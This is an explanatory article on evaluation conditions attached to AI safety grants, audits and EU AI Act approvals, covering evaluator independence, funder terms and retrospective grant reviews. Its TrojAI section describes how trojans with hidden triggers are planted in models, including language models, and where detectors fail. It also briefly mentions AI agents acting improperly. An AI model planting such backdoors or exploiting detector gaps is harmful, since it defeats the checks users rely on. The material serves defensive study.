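# Evaluation conditions attached to funded AI safety research and audits

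## What an evaluation condition is

An evaluation condition is a requirement, attached to money, permission or access, that somebody evaluate a project, an AI model or a company. A funder of AI safety research (work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) may write one into a grant. A regulator may make an approval depend on one, and an AI company may let outsiders try an unreleased model only if they test it on agreed terms. Whoever sets the condition wants evidence that the work succeeded or that the model is safe. The quality of that evidence depends heavily on what the condition specifies, which can be very little.

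The word "evaluation" means different things to the people who sign these agreements. In public policy, OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines it as the "systematic and objective assessment" of a planned, ongoing or finished piece of work, including its design and results. The glossary began in development aid, and governments now use it more widely. AI researchers usually mean something narrower. They give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, sometimes to measure what it can do and sometimes to find bad behaviour, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. A grants officer and a machine-learning team can therefore agree to "an evaluation" and expect different documents.

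In 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted improperly or in ways their developers had not expected, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would expand their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR. NPR also reported that in September six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Illinois had already enacted an audit law in July.

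### Four roles

Four roles recur in these arrangements. The imposing body sets the condition. The evaluator examines the work of the evaluated party, which is a team or company. The intended user is the person or organisation expected to rely on the result.

Accountants have made similar distinctions for years. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) is a national edition of an international standard for checking claims other than past financial accounts. It names a "responsible party", which answers for the thing under examination, a "practitioner", who examines it, and the "intended users" of the report. It also names an "engaging party", which hires the practitioner. This last role is useful because whoever demands an evaluation may not be the one who hires the evaluator. A funder may do both, while a legislature may demand an audit and leave the audited company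 to choose and pay the auditor.

One organisation can hold several roles at once. A research team that tests its own method, for example, is both the evaluated party and the evaluator. The accountants' standard limits this by requiring that the practitioner's conclusion raise the confidence of somebody other than the responsible party. Under that standard, a check that a company orders purely for its own benefit is not assurance, though it may be excellent engineering.

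The intended user of an evaluation is the easiest role to forget. Before a release, a developer needs to know what to fix, while an official deciding whether it should go ahead needs to know how much risk remains after the fixes. A week of testing could serve either of them, but each would certainly need a different report and probably different tests.

### From monitoring to certification

**Monitoring** is reporting on activity, spending and milestones. OECD/IsDB define it slightly more broadly, as the continuing collection of data on set indicators, including signs that the intended results are being achieved. The narrower sense is safer for reading a grant agreement, since most of what funders receive as monitoring concerns money and progress. A funder can learn from it that a team hired two engineers on schedule without learning whether the team's method works.

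In **self-evaluation**, the people who designed and delivered the work also assess whether the method works. OECD/IsDB distinguish this from internal evaluation, in which another unit of the same organisation examines the work and reports to management. The distinction can matter a good deal inside a company but matters less from outside, because when the company as a whole is being evaluated, a test by its own safety team is still self-evaluation.

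**External evaluation** is evaluation by another organisation. OECD/IsDB reserve the term for evaluators outside both the body that funds the work and the body that carries it out. Usage in AI is looser, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts work as third-party assessment even when outsiders mainly add expertise or capacity that the developer's own team lacks. The looser meaning, in which any other organisation counts regardless of who chose and paid it, has the advantage of keeping people from assuming that an external evaluator is independent.

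**Independent evaluation** is the stronger claim. For OECD/IsDB, the evaluator must be free from undue political influence and organisational pressure, have full access to information, and have the autonomy to investigate and to report what the evidence supports. In terms of the four roles, the evaluated party cannot use money, selection, access or editing to steer the findings or their publication. Hiring outsiders often helps, but an outsider who depends on the evaluated party for all four has little independence.

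**Audit** has the least settled meaning of these terms. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants uses the word only for checks of past financial accounts and calls every other check of this type an "assurance engagement". OECD/IsDB apply it to risk management, control and governance, and recognise both internal and external auditing. In AI policy, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a qualified party examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. In all these uses, an external audit is a check against stated criteria that ends in a formal conclusion. An ordinary evaluation can stop at a measurement, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed, but an auditor must also conclude whether the company's claim about hacking is accurate.

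Even then, the conclusion may be weaker than it sounds, because a reader who sees only the word "assured" can't easily tell which level of assurance was given. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants standard, a practitioner who gives "reasonable assurance" states an opinion on the matter itself. For "limited assurance", the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error.

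In **certification**, a recognised body issues a certificate stating that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. The body usually bases this on an audit or a test. Certification is useful because a buyer or an official can rely on the certificate without reading the evidence, but this is also its main weakness when the standard is poor or the product has changed since the test.

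### Two objects of evaluation

An evaluation condition can apply to a safety research project or to an AI developer and its models. The two need different questions.

An evaluation of a research project should find out whether the method works and whether the grant achieved anything. The second question requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the money. The grant may have achieved nothing even if the method works, because the team would have built it anyway or because nobody used it.

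An evaluation of a developer or a model tests whether it is as safe as the company claims. These companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A system card is a report that a developer often publishes with a new model, including evaluation results. A safety framework is a developer's policy for handling severe risks. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, staff first test whether a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold and, if it does, test whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

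Testing the model alone may miss much of the risk. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. They say an evaluator who draws a conclusion about the company from one component makes an "abstraction error".

A similar error is to treat an evaluation of a method as an evaluation of a model. Suppose researchers show that a new safeguard works in their experiments, and a developer then cites the result in a system card as evidence that its model is safe. The researchers evaluated the method, but nobody has yet established that the developer installed it properly or that it works on this model.

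### An invented grant

The following example is invented. A funder gives a team £500,000 to build a detector of deceptive model answers, which is to say software that reads an AI model's replies and flags those that mislead the user. On evaluation, the grant agreement says only that the project "must be evaluated". The phrase has no agent, so the agreement does not even establish that anybody outside the team has to take part. It leaves six questions open:

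1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who chooses the evaluator?
3. What may the evaluator see?
4. What standard does the evaluator apply?
5. Who controls publication?
6. What decision follows?

More often than one might expect, one party pays for an evaluation and another chooses the evaluator. If the team pays out of its £500,000, testing leaves less money for building, so the team has a reason to prefer a cheap evaluation. The funder could remove that pressure by paying separately. But if the team still picks the evaluator, it can pick a friendly one, and an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to please the team.

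Access could mean a demonstration on examples that the team selected, or it could mean the code, the training data and the versions that failed. With only the demonstration, an evaluator cannot tell whether the detector saw the test examples during training, in which case a high score might mostly reflect memorization. Access also includes time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release, but got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

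The choice of standard can turn the same detector from a success into a failure, and some arithmetic (also invented) shows how. Say that the detector catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The team tests it on 1,000 answers, half of them deceptive. The detector classifies 925 correctly, and about 95% of its flags are right. Now a company runs it on 10,000 ordinary answers, of which 1% are deceptive. The detector catches 90 of the 100 deceptive answers, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones:

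90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

So about 85% of the flags are false alarms. Neither test contains a mistake. A researcher comparing two detectors might reasonably prefer the balanced set, while a company that pays staff to read every flag needs the second figure. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants standard, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. Nobody can judge whether the detector's criteria are relevant until somebody has named the user.

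Publication terms matter when the results are bad, because if the team can withhold the report, outsiders who see no report cannot tell whether the test failed or is late. Developers have similar power over tests of their models. Brundage and colleagues note that access to non-public information typically comes through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

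The invented agreement ties no decision to the result, so the project would be treated the same whether the detector did well or badly. The funder could have promised a second payment if the detector kept false alarms below a stated rate on realistic data. This would also have helped with setting the standard, because it is hard to say how accurate a detector should be without knowing how someone plans to use it.

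Evaluators use a document called the terms of reference to settle some of this in advance. As OECD/IsDB defines it, the document sets out the purpose and scope of an evaluation, the methods, the standard for judging performance, the time and resources, and the reporting requirements. That would answer the fourth question and parts of the third and fifth. The definition doesn't require the funder to say who selects the evaluator, who pays for the work, or what happens afterwards. Those answers have to go into the grant itself, preferably before the team spends the £500,000.

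### Four borderline cases

A quarterly progress report is normally monitoring. The team reports that it has collected its data and spent a quarter of the budget, and the funder learns whether the project is on track. If the report also gives the detector's error rate on examples the team set aside for testing, that part is a brief self-evaluation, whatever the funder's form is called.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If the grantee writes the items, runs the test and reports the score, this is clearly self-evaluation, even if the grantee publishes the score. It is less obvious when somebody else built the benchmark. The grantee then has less freedom over the standard, which is an improvement, but it still decides how to run the test, how many times, and which score to report. If an outside group reran the test, it would become an external evaluation. The Frontier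 Model Forum says that when outsiders replicate tests of AI models, they often find errors in the original set-up or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording.

A paid outside tester whose report needs the developer's approval is doing external evaluation, but not independent evaluation. Whether the fee compromises independence is debatable, but the approval right is enough to do so because it gives the developer editorial control. A right to comment is different. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and keep sensitive details out of the public version, while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. Contracts may not clearly separate the two rights, so the question is whether the tester can publish a finding that is accurate, safe to disclose and unwelcome to the developer.

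*A regulator's inspection.* The regulator is both the imposing body and the evaluator, and often the main intended user. The inspection is external to the company. It is probably also independent of the company if inspectors can demand records and publish without permission, although the OECD/IsDB definition also requires freedom from undue political influence, which a public body may lack. The inspection is an audit in substance if it checks the company against written rules and ends in a formal finding, even if accountants would call it something else. A visit to gather information is not an audit. Even an inspection that qualifies may be narrow in scope. OECD/IsDB distinguish audits of compliance with rules from audits of performance, and confirming that a developer filed its safety framework on time does not show whether the safeguards work.

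## Conditions that funders attach to AI safety grants

AI safety funders usually give more detail than the invented agreement did, but most of it concerns reporting. Their published terms often make clear how frequently a grantee must send updates, though they are much less clear about how anyone will find out whether the method works.

### What funders ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and funds research. Its Alignment Project pays for work on AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions. Under the 2025 first-round terms in its *How to apply*, AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, provided they report on agreed milestones. It will consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances. The milestone reports are for monitoring, so they needn't show whether a grantee's method works.

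At the end of the project, the grantee must also submit a "final evaluation report" on its findings, deliverables and overall impact. The Alignment Project's staff then review this self-evaluation to judge whether the grantee achieved the agreed outcomes. The terms don't require staff to rerun anything, so they may be judging little more than the grantee's own account.

How much AISI learns from this depends on the wording of the outcomes. Suppose the team building the deception detector agrees to "publish a paper on detecting deceptive answers". A paper showing that the detector fails would satisfy that outcome, which is reasonable for research, but the team would not be obliged to measure the detector's performance. It would have to do so if the agreed outcome were "detect 80% of deceptive answers in data the team has not seen", and a paper reporting failure would no longer be enough.

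Shortlisted applicants to AISI refine their proposals with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors then assesses the proposals. AISI does not require the same independence for the final review, so sponsors could in principle judge projects they helped to shape.

AISI's Challenge Fund makes smaller grants, from £50,000 to £200,000. According to AISI's *Grants*, grantees must attend regular meetings and send progress updates against "financial and non-financial performance metrics". AISI again pays monthly in arrears. These conditions are mostly monitoring, unless a non-financial metric measures how well the method works rather than just counting papers.

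The Challenge Fund also asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without its money. Applicants have the most reason to exaggerate this need when they apply, and the published terms do not require anyone to check afterwards whether the research depended on the grant.

In an earlier scheme, launched in 2024, AISI funded work on protecting society and infrastructure from the effects of AI. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, AISI's document for applicants, explains how AISI would "monitor and evaluate" the projects: programme officers would keep in regular contact with grantees, who also had to present work in progress at meetings. AISI set success criteria mainly for the first phase as a whole, which was meant to find promising directions for larger grants and build a shared understanding of the field. AISI selected 20 projects, and the phase could meet those criteria even if most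 of them failed, provided the failures were informative.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, asks grantees for progress reports twice a year. Under its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), grantees describe their spending and outcomes and compare their progress with agreed milestones. Its *Secure AI Grant* calls these "basic reporting requirements". The reports are a form of monitoring, with some self-evaluation when grantees report on outcomes. Foresight typically pays in one lump sum, after which a bad report can affect only the next grant. It may split large multi-year grants into tranches that depend on milestones.

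Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the property it claims to measure, among the selection criteria. For example, if a team proposes to measure hacking ability with multiple-choice questions, a reviewer could object that the score may mostly reflect what the model remembers about hacking. This criterion is for evaluating proposals, and after selection the company promises only check-ins for up to six months.

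Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) requires grantees to get the company's written approval before they publish work that uses its materials or refers to it. The company encourages publication and claims no ownership of the research, but the terms don't limit the grounds on which it may refuse approval. This gives the company editorial control, which matters most if a grantee uses the grant credits to study the company's own models and finds something embarrassing. The terms don't require a final report or an outside test.

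Two other large sources of money are harder to classify. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Several of them are building evaluations of AI models. These projects would still need evaluating themselves, because somebody would have to check that the new tests measure what they should. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a 2025 call for technical AI safety research. The announcement and the call for proposals aren't grant agreements, so they can't show that the grants came without conditions.

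AISI, Foresight and Thinking Machines Lab publish conditions, none of which requires an independent test of the result, though some make one easier. AISI required its systemic-safety grantees to make reasonable efforts to share their findings and to release any software under an open-source licence. An outside group with funding could therefore test the software later.

### A funder that keeps the test

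A funder can also control the test and require every grantee to take it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, did this in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020.

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in an AI model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. An image classifier might recognise road signs correctly but misread a stop sign that has a small red shape on it. IARPA wanted software that could examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. It intended the software for end users who receive a finished model and may know little about how it was trained.

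IARPA paid several research teams to build detectors. It gave the testing to a separate group that included the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government measurement laboratory. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe the procedure, which ran roughly as follows in a typical detection round:

1. NIST trained a large number of AI models and planted trojans in about half of them. It published some as training examples and kept the rest as a test set and a holdout set.
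2. Each team built a detector using the published models. It packed the detector into a container, a single file that includes all the software the detector needs.
3. The team uploaded the container, and NIST ran it on the secret test models in an isolated virtual machine with no network connection.
4. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could revise their detectors and submit again roughly every 12 hours.
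5. NIST ran detectors on the holdout set to find out whether teams had used their repeated attempts to learn about the test set.

NIST kept the test models instead of sending them to the teams and asking for answers. Researchers with access to the models might have inspected them by hand, and IARPA wanted a tool that worked without the researchers. Some of the burden fell on the teams, because research code often needs its author nearby to keep it running, and theirs had to run unattended on someone else's machine.

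Each test item was an entire AI model, so the programme needed many models. The first round had 1,000 published models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models, and by the end NIST's team had produced 19,264. The team published fewer training examples in later rounds, sometimes just one clean model and one with a trojan, on the grounds that real users would also have little data.

**The metrics.** At first, NIST scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning a low probability to the truth. If a detector gives probability *p* that a model has a trojan, then:

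penalty = −ln(*p*) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean

A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of about 0.69, and NIST set the target for early rounds at half of that. The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes. It is 2.3 when a detector gives a clean model a probability of 0.9, and 6.9 when it gives 0.999. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, and they spent significant time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving their detectors.

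The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main detection metric. This is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. ROC-AUC removed the incentive to tweak probabilities, but it doesn't show what score should trigger an alarm or how many alarms would be false.

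NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* gives holdout scores for four teams whose detectors had met the target on the test set. The best detector, from IceTorch, had a cross-entropy of 0.22 and a ROC-AUC of 0.97. The weakest of the four scored 0.41 and 0.89. Several teams beat the target again on the holdout models, and NIST concluded that the teams as a group had not over-fitted to the test set.

The programme moved on from image classifiers to language tasks, object detection, malware analysis, simulated games and, by 2024, large language models. Between rounds, the test team investigated where the detectors stopped working. In one experiment, it ran detectors from three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 on models from the other rounds. Reese and colleagues found that the ARM-UCSD team's detectors, which had done well in their own round in December 2020, did poorly on models from the rounds before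 and after. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's detectors worked more broadly with each round.

In the February 2021 round, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's second, third and fourth entries scored very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the target. If the team had reported its own scores on the published models, as an ordinary grantee might, the failed entries would have looked better than the successful one.

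Even a perfect score on hidden data could be misleading. In a language-model round in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0. But the official test set had only 12 models, and every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The test team then tried a dozen models with less reliable triggers. The detectors' results varied, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. When the team had made a similar change in an earlier round, on question answering, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Less reliable triggers therefore don't always defeat detectors, and IARPA could not have predicted the 2024 drop from the leaderboard.

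IARPA later asked teams to remove trojans as well. NIST scored the repaired models by "fidelity", which multiplies the fraction of the attack that the repair removed by the fraction of normal performance that the model kept. As an invented example, suppose that a trigger worked 100% of the time before the repair and 20% afterwards, while the model's accuracy on clean inputs fell from 90% to 81%:

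(100 − 20) ÷ 100 × 81 ÷ 90 = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The multiplication stops a team from winning by wrecking the model to remove the trojan. The best entry scored only about 0.52 in a leaderboard snapshot from one language-model round. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. They also report that false alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models can develop weaknesses that look like trojans.

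These findings are useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on a detector, and milestone reports would probably not have produced them. But the design would not suit every funder. NIST could mark the detectors because it had planted the trojans itself and knew the right answers. A funder of theoretical work on whether future AI systems will share human goals has no known answers to mark the results against. Planted trojans are also less realistic, so a detector that finds NIST's may miss ones that a hostile government has designed. The programme did not cover AI agents or language models much larger than about seven billion parameters, so its scores are weak evidence of how well detectors would work on the systems that frontier developers now sell.

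The programme as a whole had a less demanding evaluation than its detectors did. IARPA staff, the testers and the research teams helped write the final report, so its conclusion that TrojAI succeeded is a self-evaluation, although it rests on external tests. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence, reported the programme manager's count of slightly more than 150 publications. Neither that count nor the leaderboard shows how many good detectors researchers would have built without IARPA's money.

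DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, used a related design in GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme on defending AI models against inputs crafted to fool them. GARD also had an evaluation team separate from the teams that built the defences. It put more emphasis on shared tools, and its evaluators released their test platform, Armory, for anyone to use. A public platform makes results easier for outsiders to repeat. TrojAI's secret models protect better against builders who tune their work to the test. A funder who can afford both would therefore do well to publish the software and keep the test data secret.

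### Going back to old grants

Somebody can still try to find out later what grants achieved if the funder didn't arrange a test in advance. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, did this for two early rounds of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). The fund pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including risks from AI, though not all of the grants he reviewed were for research. Ozzie Gooen suggested the review while looking into whether charitable projects of this kind should be evaluated more. The fund itself did not commission it.

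Sempere worked quickly and mostly alone. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, at least two years after the award, and compared what he found with what one might have expected from the grant. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest. The other 23 came out as follows:

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
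| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. His table gives a slightly higher rate, since the top two categories hold 11 of the 23 grants (48%) and about 41% of the money. The six grants in the bottom category, which have very little information, create more serious uncertainty. The success rate by number was 48% if they all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. They also received 36% of the money, more than any other category.

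When Sempere followed up on some of the grants that had little public evidence of work, he learned that the grantees had produced things that were unpublished or hard to find. A one-page final report from each grantee, available to evaluators, might have settled several of these cases. Grantees apparently sent reviews of their work to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Sempere suggests using them to make this sort of evaluation routine.

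Two of Sempere's published examples show that the evidence could be weak even when he found plenty. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 for the nine he made after the grant, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he acknowledged that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which views don't measure. For the other grant, $50,000 to support a community centre in Moscow, Sempere relied mainly on what the organiser told him.

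The review did not estimate what would have happened without the grants. Miles, for example, already received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon and might have made many of the same videos anyway. Sempere's categories also depend on expectations that nobody had set in advance. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), its account of the larger of the two rounds, includes some of the reasoning behind the grants. That reasoning helps a later evaluator, but reasons for making a grant do not define what would count as success, and Sempere sometimes found them opaque.

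Arb Research, a consultancy, surveyed former participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers to the field into small research teams, and tracked their later careers. It tried to estimate how many had become safety researchers because of the camp. This is a better question than whether participants did well afterwards, because a selective programme attracts people who would do well anyway. But the estimate depends heavily on people's guesses about the careers they would otherwise have had, and those who benefited may have been more willing to fill in the survey. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, so it was external but not clearly independent. It also evaluated the camp as a way of recruiting researchers, so it does not show whether the teams' research was good.

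### The case for light conditions

Many people who fund this research would defend attaching few conditions to grants. They can argue that nobody knows which approaches to AI safety will work, so a good team may need to abandon its plan halfway through. A grant that depends on the original milestones gives the team a reason to continue with an idea it no longer believes in. A fixed test can also distort the work. TrojAI's teams spent their time adjusting probabilities, which was a sensible response to the scoring rule but wasn't what IARPA wanted.

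Cost is another reason, especially for small teams. Foresight's grants start at about $10,000, and an outside evaluation could easily use up all of that. Coefficient Giving's call ranged from quick grants for access to AI models to the launch of new organisations, and a rule that suits one would be unreasonable for the other. Most funders could not afford a test like TrojAI's. Reese and colleagues say that even the simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100, a powerful AI chip. At that rate, the 1,583 models in the February 2021 round alone would have needed roughly 8,000 to 16,000 hours of chip time.

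A funder that practises "hits-based" giving judges its grants as a portfolio. It accepts that most will fail because it expects a few large successes to make up for the rest. Foresight explicitly favours high-risk, high-reward projects. In a hypothetical example, a funder makes 20 grants of £100,000. Nineteen achieve nothing, and one produces a method the funder would have paid £10 million for. Although 95% of the grants failed, the funder received value worth five times what it spent. If it had funded only projects that looked likely to pass an evaluation, it might have rejected the successful one.

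Sempere kept most of his assessments private because a negative review, which might well be wrong, could harm the reputation of someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He shared them with some of the fund's members, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful.

These arguments are good reasons not to punish failure, but funders still need to find out about it. The funder in the example did well only because one grant produced something valuable, and it needs a way to know that this happened. Sempere says a success rate of 30 to 40% may mean that the Long-Term Future Fund was taking the right amount of risk. It may also mean that the fund chose badly. Telling these apart would require knowing how large the successes were and whether they would have happened anyway, and his review couldn't establish either.

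A hits-based funder cannot judge how well it chooses grants just by waiting for hits. If each grant has a 5% chance of being a hit, the chance that 20 grants produce none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a much worse funder, whose grants each have a 1% chance, it is about 82%. A run of 20 failures is therefore weak evidence about how well the funder chooses, and gathering much more could take many years. The funder can learn faster from intermediate evidence, such as whether a method works on data its developers have never seen, or whether anyone outside the team uses it. Light grant conditions seldom make anyone responsible for collecting that evidence.

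A grant can require a lot of administration but little evaluation, or the reverse. AISI pays in arrears, so a small team must normally cover a month's costs before it receives any money, and it must report on its milestones to be paid. These conditions protect public funds against a team that does no work, but they do little to show whether the work was good. A funder worried about the burden on small teams could ask for fewer progress reports and one decent test of the work.

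The test needn't apply to every grant. Suppose a funder makes 40 grants averaging £100,000, picks four at random when they finish, and pays outside researchers £30,000 per grant to try to reproduce the main result. That costs £120,000, or 3% of the £4 million it gave away. (The figures are again invented, and some results would cost far more to reproduce.) Random selection matters because the funder would otherwise be tempted to pick its favourites. It wouldn't learn much about the other 36 grants from four tests, but every team would have a reason to keep its data and code in order. The funder could also write down, when it makes each grant, what it expects to happen and how confident it is. This costs almost nothing, places no burden on the grantee, and would have given Sempere something firmer to compare the outcomes with.

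It is harder to find out what the money changed, but choosing some grantees at random could help. AISI told applicants for its systemic-safety grants that it might use partial randomisation to draw up the shortlist, because it expected so many applications. A funder that chooses at random among applications of similar quality can later compare the people it funded with those it rejected, since the two groups will initially differ mainly by chance. AISI presented this as a way of choosing applicants, not as an evaluation, and with only 20 funded projects, the comparison could detect only a very large effect. A funder that makes hundreds of small grants could learn much more, if it kept in touch with the applicants it rejected.

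## Evaluation required before approval

An **approval condition** is an evaluation condition that must be met before a company sells a system, a trial begins or a study involves people. Legislators may require an evaluation before the sale of software for screening job applicants, for example, because the software puts other people at risk, whereas a funder that never tests a project mostly risks its own money. Despite the name, an approval condition sometimes doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve anything.

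Other duties begin or continue after release. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (broadly, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must monitor how it performs in use and report serious incidents. Monitoring can catch failures that no test anticipated, but by then the system may have hurt someone. The provider must write its monitoring plan before the sale because the plan is part of the system's technical documentation. An assessor can therefore confirm before the sale that the plan exists, but not that the provider will follow it.

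### Conformity assessment

A **conformity assessment** is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education and remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a product (such as a medical device), or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, so a frontier developer need not put a new model through this process merely because it is powerful.

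The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Together with the European Commission's *Article 43*, which sets out the procedures, it produces the following arrangement:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
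| Other listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under listed EU laws, such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product law requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Most types of system on the Annex III list are therefore in the hands of their own providers. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, which has three steps:

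1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing and testing the product, complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring plan are consistent with that documentation.

The provider also wrote the documentation, so this is self-evaluation and has the usual weaknesses. The documentation must include test results, but the provider can rely on tests it has already run.

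A **notified body** is an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can look at the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can run its own. This is a much more serious check, although the provider normally chooses the notified body. When a system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

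The 2026 amendments made the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the delegation if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but can no longer choose a lenient one.

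**Harmonised standards** are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system whose provider follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" as a substitute.

For biometric systems, who does the assessment also depends on the standards. A provider that has applied them in full may do the assessment itself. It must go to a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard, or if there are no standards or common specifications to apply. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body needs to examine only the restricted part.

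Providers of hiring software still assess their own systems when a standard is missing, but they have only the Act's general wording to measure against. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these systems, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

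The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months from 2 August 2026, largely because of delays in the standards. They also blamed delays in setting up national authorities. Meanwhile, notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices can assess the AI in those products if they meet certain requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

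Systems already on sale are largely exempt. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment unless it changes the design significantly. Someone who buys the system in 2029 might reasonably but wrongly assume that it has been assessed. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

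A provider that has completed an assessment must repeat it after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, this doesn't include changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The exception is sensible if the plan sets narrow limits, since repeating the assessment after every small update would be impractical. But if the plan is vague, the system on sale could become very different from the one the provider assessed.

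### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), the idea first appeared in British financial regulation in 2016, and studies suggest that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty. This benefits companies, and possibly regulators, but it is not evidence that the products were safer.

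*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox running, or to take part in a shared one, by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Companies don't have to use a sandbox, but those that do must agree a plan with the authority that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. The authority then gives guidance, helps to identify risks and checks whether the company's measures against them work. It can suspend the testing temporarily or permanently if no effective mitigation is possible.

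At the end, the authority writes an **exit report** on the activities, the results and what the participants learned. If the company asks, the authority also supplies written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. The company may use both documents in its conformity assessment, and notified bodies must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment.

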